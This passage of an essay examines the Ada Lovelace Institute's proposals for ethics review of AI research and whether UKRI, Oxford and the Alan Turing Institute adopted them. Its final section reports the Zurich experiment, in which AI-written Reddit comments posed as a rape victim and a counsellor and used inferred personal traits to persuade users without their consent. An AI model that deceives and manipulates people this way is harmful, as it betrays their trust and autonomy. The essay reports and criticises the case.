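The third recommendation is that committees recruit from the humanities and social sciences as well as computer science, and include people from groups that the research may affect. The authors' example is the SAIL Databank, which holds about 30 billion records on people in Wales. The panel that considers requests to use the data includes members of the public, along with representatives of health bodies and the Welsh government.

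A seat on a committee doesn't guarantee influence, and a lone patient may hesitate to contradict a room full of professors. Petermann and the co-authors recognise this and want institutions to pay outside members fairly and study whether their presence makes a difference.

They also suggest recruiting legal, communications or marketing staff so that committees speak to a wider audience. This is strange, because the report criticises Google for sending sensitive papers to its lawyers and public relations staff. Marketing staff may well notice what would upset the public, but they also have a reason to protect the institution's image.

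### Training hubs and company labs

The proposed hubs would collect guidance, contact details for outside experts and, with the researchers' permission, past applications, so that committees could see how they had decided similar cases. The hubs would also list datasets that researchers should avoid. For example, ethical concerns led Duke University to withdraw a set of videos recorded on its campus, but computer vision researchers continued to use it. Hubs are probably the easiest of the eight proposals to carry out, because an institution can start one without changing its committee's powers.

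Company labs would have to publish their review criteria and report how many studies they had approved, amended or rejected, and why. They would also consult outside experts and ideally give some of them seats on their review boards. "Looking before we leap" cites DeepMind as an example of good practice, which said it had consulted more than 30 outside experts about its work on protein folding.

Some workshop participants objected that rivals could learn a company's research plans. The authors reply that companies can discuss general problems without confidential details, for example through the Partnership on AI, and then report what they changed as a result. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to be careful with outside reviewers, but it doesn't justify hiding the review criteria, which needn't mention any particular project.

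### Principles, incentives and money

"Belmont 2.0" would turn general AI principles into guidance for research. The authors want Britain to push for it through a body such as the OECD. They want it to set a minimum global standard that leaves room for local differences, and to give more influence to regions that earlier codes neglected. They admit that principles alone won't solve the problem. Bernstein and colleagues cite a review that found 63 sets of ethical AI principles, so another set might not help much. The original Belmont Report mattered partly because the US government turned its principles into binding rules, and no international body has that power over AI research.

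The seventh recommendation is for funders, conferences and journals to ask for impact statements and reward good ones. Funders would have to change more than their application forms. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) observe in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders often ask about "public benefit" and "societal needs", which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Stanford avoids this by asking directly about risks and withholding funding until it gets an adequate answer.

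Finally, the authors want the British government to set aside money for ethics training and committees, including in future versions of its National AI Strategy. They don't say how much, which makes the proposals as a whole hard to judge. Multi-stage review and paid outside members are the expensive parts, and a committee that can barely keep up with one review per project can't take on three more without extra funding.

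## Have institutions acted on the proposals?

A few institutions have acted on parts of the proposals, but none seems to have adopted them all. The best evidence comes from the University of Oxford, whose central ethics committee read the report while revising its own process and is now making several similar changes.

Documented use of "Looking before we leap" by an institution is stronger evidence of the report's influence than press coverage, academic discussion or a similar policy. Journalists and academics can discuss the report without anybody changing a procedure, and a university that introduced repeated reviews may not have read it.

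### Press coverage and citations

The higher education press covered the report when it came out. Times Higher Education's *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* (2022) opened with the claim that university ethics panels are "unfit" for the problems AI research raises, and summarised the proposals for impact statements, broader membership and payment for members. Research Professional News gave a similar warning the same month.

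Times Higher Education described the recommendations as a way to stop projects such as facial recognition that claims to identify criminals. Petermann and the co-authors did not go that far. They left open whether a committee could reject a project over its effects on society. Strait, quoted in the article, was more hopeful than its opening line, and said that committees could play an important role with the right resources and expertise. In the comments, someone who teaches ethics to computer science students wrote that their classes already discuss whether a project should be done at all, so some departments had probably been doing a little of this before the recommendations.

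Kherroubi Garcia's 2023 summary of the report isn't independent attention, since it comes from a co-author.

In academic work, Kerasidou and colleagues cite the report mostly for the problems it describes, such as the difficulty of assessing AI proposals and the habit of falling back on data protection law. They also list it among several works that support training and continuing contact between researchers and committees. Their citation names only the Institute, not Petermann.

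### The claim by UK Research and Innovation

Before the report was published, UKRI announced that the recommendations had "been incorporated" into the Arts and Humanities Research Council's new responsible AI programme. It directed readers to its call for a programme director, *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, with a budget of £3.5 million over three years.

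Applicants had to show experience across disciplines, provide a data management plan and "ethical information", and include the Ada Lovelace Institute as a partner. The call does not mention the report, impact statements or repeated ethics review. Some of its aims are broadly similar to the report's. For example, the council planned about five later projects that would place ethics researchers in technical teams.

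Applications closed in July 2022, almost five months before the report came out. The council may well have seen a draft, but UKRI's statement isn't evidence of how it responded to the finished report.

UKRI also had an interest in the project's success. The council had paid for the study, and it reserved at least £288,000 a year of the programme director's grant for the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Institute had a representative on the selection panel, and applicants needed its letter of support. According to the Institute's *Ada background and role in AI ecosystem programme* (2022), the council expected the Institute to have a "strategic decision-making role" in the programme. None of this is improper, but the Institute's ideas could have reached the programme through its staff even without this report.

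The programme is now called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID). Petermann and the co-authors thank one of its two directors, Shannon Vallor, among their workshop participants and interviewees. The programme's later call for larger projects, UKRI's *AHRC: BRAID Responsible AI Demonstrators* (2024), supports UKRI's claim better. Applicants had up to 500 words to identify their project's ethical issues and explain how they would manage them, and anyone who saw no issues had to explain why. Those who planned to study people also had to name any body that needed to approve the work.

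This is fairly close to the recommendation that funders ask for impact statements, and assessors judged the answers. However, the question may come from UKRI's usual application form. The call doesn't mention the report or require a second ethics review once a project is under way. Nobody outside UKRI seems to have confirmed that the recommendations shaped the programme.

UKRI also listed DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Facebook Research and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as interested in the project, but gave no example of a company that changed its procedures. Interest does not commit an organisation to act, and DeepMind's interest may partly reflect that Bloxwich, who worked there, had contributed to the study.

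### Oxford's central ethics committee

Oxford's case is more convincing because the university had no stake in the report's success. In 2023 its central committee, which sets policy and leaves individual applications to subcommittees, began to examine whether its process suited AI research. According to Kerasidou and colleagues, the committee read "Looking before we leap", the Alan Turing Institute's ethics policy and a related report by Quinn Waeiss, who had been on the January 2023 panel with Petermann. It then consulted Oxford researchers at the March 2024 workshop.

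The workshop led to seven recommendations. When the article appeared in December 2025, the committee was setting up a panel of specialist advisers and a register of AI studies. It was also considering training for members, and monitoring applications to see whether a "rolling review" would help with projects that change a lot.

The reason for a rolling review is that AI methods develop quickly, so the best technique for a study may change between approval and the start of work. Oxford also plans to check whether its existing procedures for amendments and annual reports could serve the same purpose. If they can, a university could get much of the benefit of multi-stage review without the extra rounds that Petermann and the co-authors worried about paying for.

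Oxford had less success with societal impact. Workshop participants discussed, for example, whether committees should consider a project's energy use, but knew of no guidance on how to weigh it or at what stage. They also thought a cancer researcher would find it easier to justify heavy energy use than an artist. Kerasidou and colleagues report that these broader questions were harder to turn into actions for a committee, and that funders or bodies that control data access might handle them better. This counts against giving the job to ordinary ethics committees and in favour of a separate panel like Stanford's.

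The committee consulted many sources, and Kerasidou and colleagues don't attribute any particular change to the report, so Oxford might have done much the same without it.

### The Alan Turing Institute's policy

Two of the report's authors had worked on the Alan Turing Institute's ethics process, so the institute is a natural place to look for continuous review. In an appendix, the Ada Lovelace Institute report describes a plan borrowed from software development, where teams test and correct a program as they build it rather than only at the end. Researchers and reviewers would talk throughout a project, and the committee would review it several times.

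The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy*, which the institute last updated in December 2024, is more conventional:

| | Plan described in 2022 | Policy as of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Several reviews, for example when researchers access open data, analyse it or publish | One review, preferably before the research starts |
| Later contact | Frequent conversation between researchers and reviewers | Staff may check whether researchers have met any conditions |
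| Reviewers | Practising researchers, supported by permanent specialists | At least five reviewers, mostly researchers or fellows, and a separate panel of three to nine people |
| Power to refuse | Somebody able to reject a project that already has funding | The chief executive decides the most serious cases |

The policy applies to original research by the institute's staff, consultants and contractors, and by people on secondment to it. It also applies to outside projects if the institute contributes more than trivial resources, or if it provides only money and the recipient has no adequate ethics process. It also covers any other research connected with the institute that a reasonable person would probably have ethical concerns about.

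The policy has no general exemption for public data or for work without human subjects. If the institute's researchers wanted to train a model on the 70,000 Flickr faces, they would need a review. The policy therefore closes one of the biggest gaps the report describes.

But it doesn't schedule repeat reviews. The panel records a follow-up date with each decision, and can change its opinion if researchers don't meet the conditions or if another organisation's approval changes. A second look at a project seems to depend mostly on whether the first review raised a concern, so a harm that nobody foresaw could still go unnoticed.

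The institute's board first approved the policy in November 2021, before the report was published, so the policy was not a response to it. The plan for continuous review may have stalled, or it may continue as informal work that the policy doesn't cover. The policy was due for another review in November 2026, so it may have changed since.

### National guidance, Belmont 2.0 and company labs

Committees still have little guidance written for them. In late 2025, Kerasidou and colleagues repeated the finding that most AI guidelines neglect research ethics. They point out that the European Union's AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law, mainly addresses developers and users of AI and doesn't directly cover scientific research. Britain has relied on voluntary principles and existing regulators. Some national bodies may have issued advice that Kerasidou and colleagues don't discuss, but universities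 such as Oxford were still working out their own rules.

There is no sign that an international body has written the principles that Petermann and the co-authors wanted, a "Belmont 2.0". Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that Oxford could start talks with partners abroad about which parts of ethics review to standardise and which to leave to local committees. This suggestion would be unnecessary if the principles already existed.

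It is less clear whether company labs have acted on the proposals. The Ada Lovelace Institute searched for published review criteria in 2022 and found none, but no later survey appears to have repeated the search, so a lab may have published some since then. The relevant evidence would be rules about which studies may go ahead, because a company can publish a lot about product safety without revealing how it reviews research.

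### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

An experiment by University of Zurich researchers is an example of what multi-stage review might have caught. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the researchers used AI there without users' consent between November 2024 and March 2025. They posted AI-written comments from several accounts to see whether the comments changed people's minds.

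The forum's volunteer moderators revealed the experiment that April (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The AI had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-written comments, but argued that their research question was important and that telling people would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

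The original application does not seem to be public, so what follows depends on the moderators' post and the university's statements to journalists.

The researchers applied to the committee in April 2024, seven months before the experiment began. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they proposed four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. Swissinfo reports that only one of the four involved AI bots. The moderators quote the researchers as citing a rule that allows group applications before each study's details are settled. The committee may therefore have known little about what the bots would say.

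The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, among other changes. But the university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee's decisions are "not legally binding" and that researchers are responsible for their own work. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the recommendations.

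According to the CMV Mod Team, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it. They used a second AI model to guess each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts, and passed those guesses to the model that wrote the replies. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* also says that nobody sought approval for the change, though it may be relying on the moderators' account.

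The second recommendation, for review at several stages, fits this case best. A review just before data collection could have examined the fake identities, and a change of method is the sort of milestone that should prompt another review. However, committees commonly expect researchers to report major changes anyway, so Zurich may have needed to enforce that existing rule more than to adopt a new one.

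An impact statement might also have helped. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to humans on the forum. Losing that trust would harm the whole community, and a form about individual participants could easily leave out such a harm. But the researchers would probably also have used the statement to argue that society needed their results.

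Asking the moderators might have been the most useful step, though they say they would have refused. They also pointed to a less intrusive method, since OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. Reusing people's posts for research raises its own questions, but it doesn't involve lying to them.

After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The ethics committee's chair promised stricter scrutiny and said the committee would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The chair also said that it couldn't prevent publication and that the risks were too small to justify suppressing the results. The researchers later decided not to publish.

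Stricter scrutiny will help only if researchers have to act on it. Petermann and the co-authors mostly write about committees that can withhold approval. In Zurich, the committee warned that the study was risky. The researchers went ahead without making the changes it recommended, and they could have ignored a second review too.
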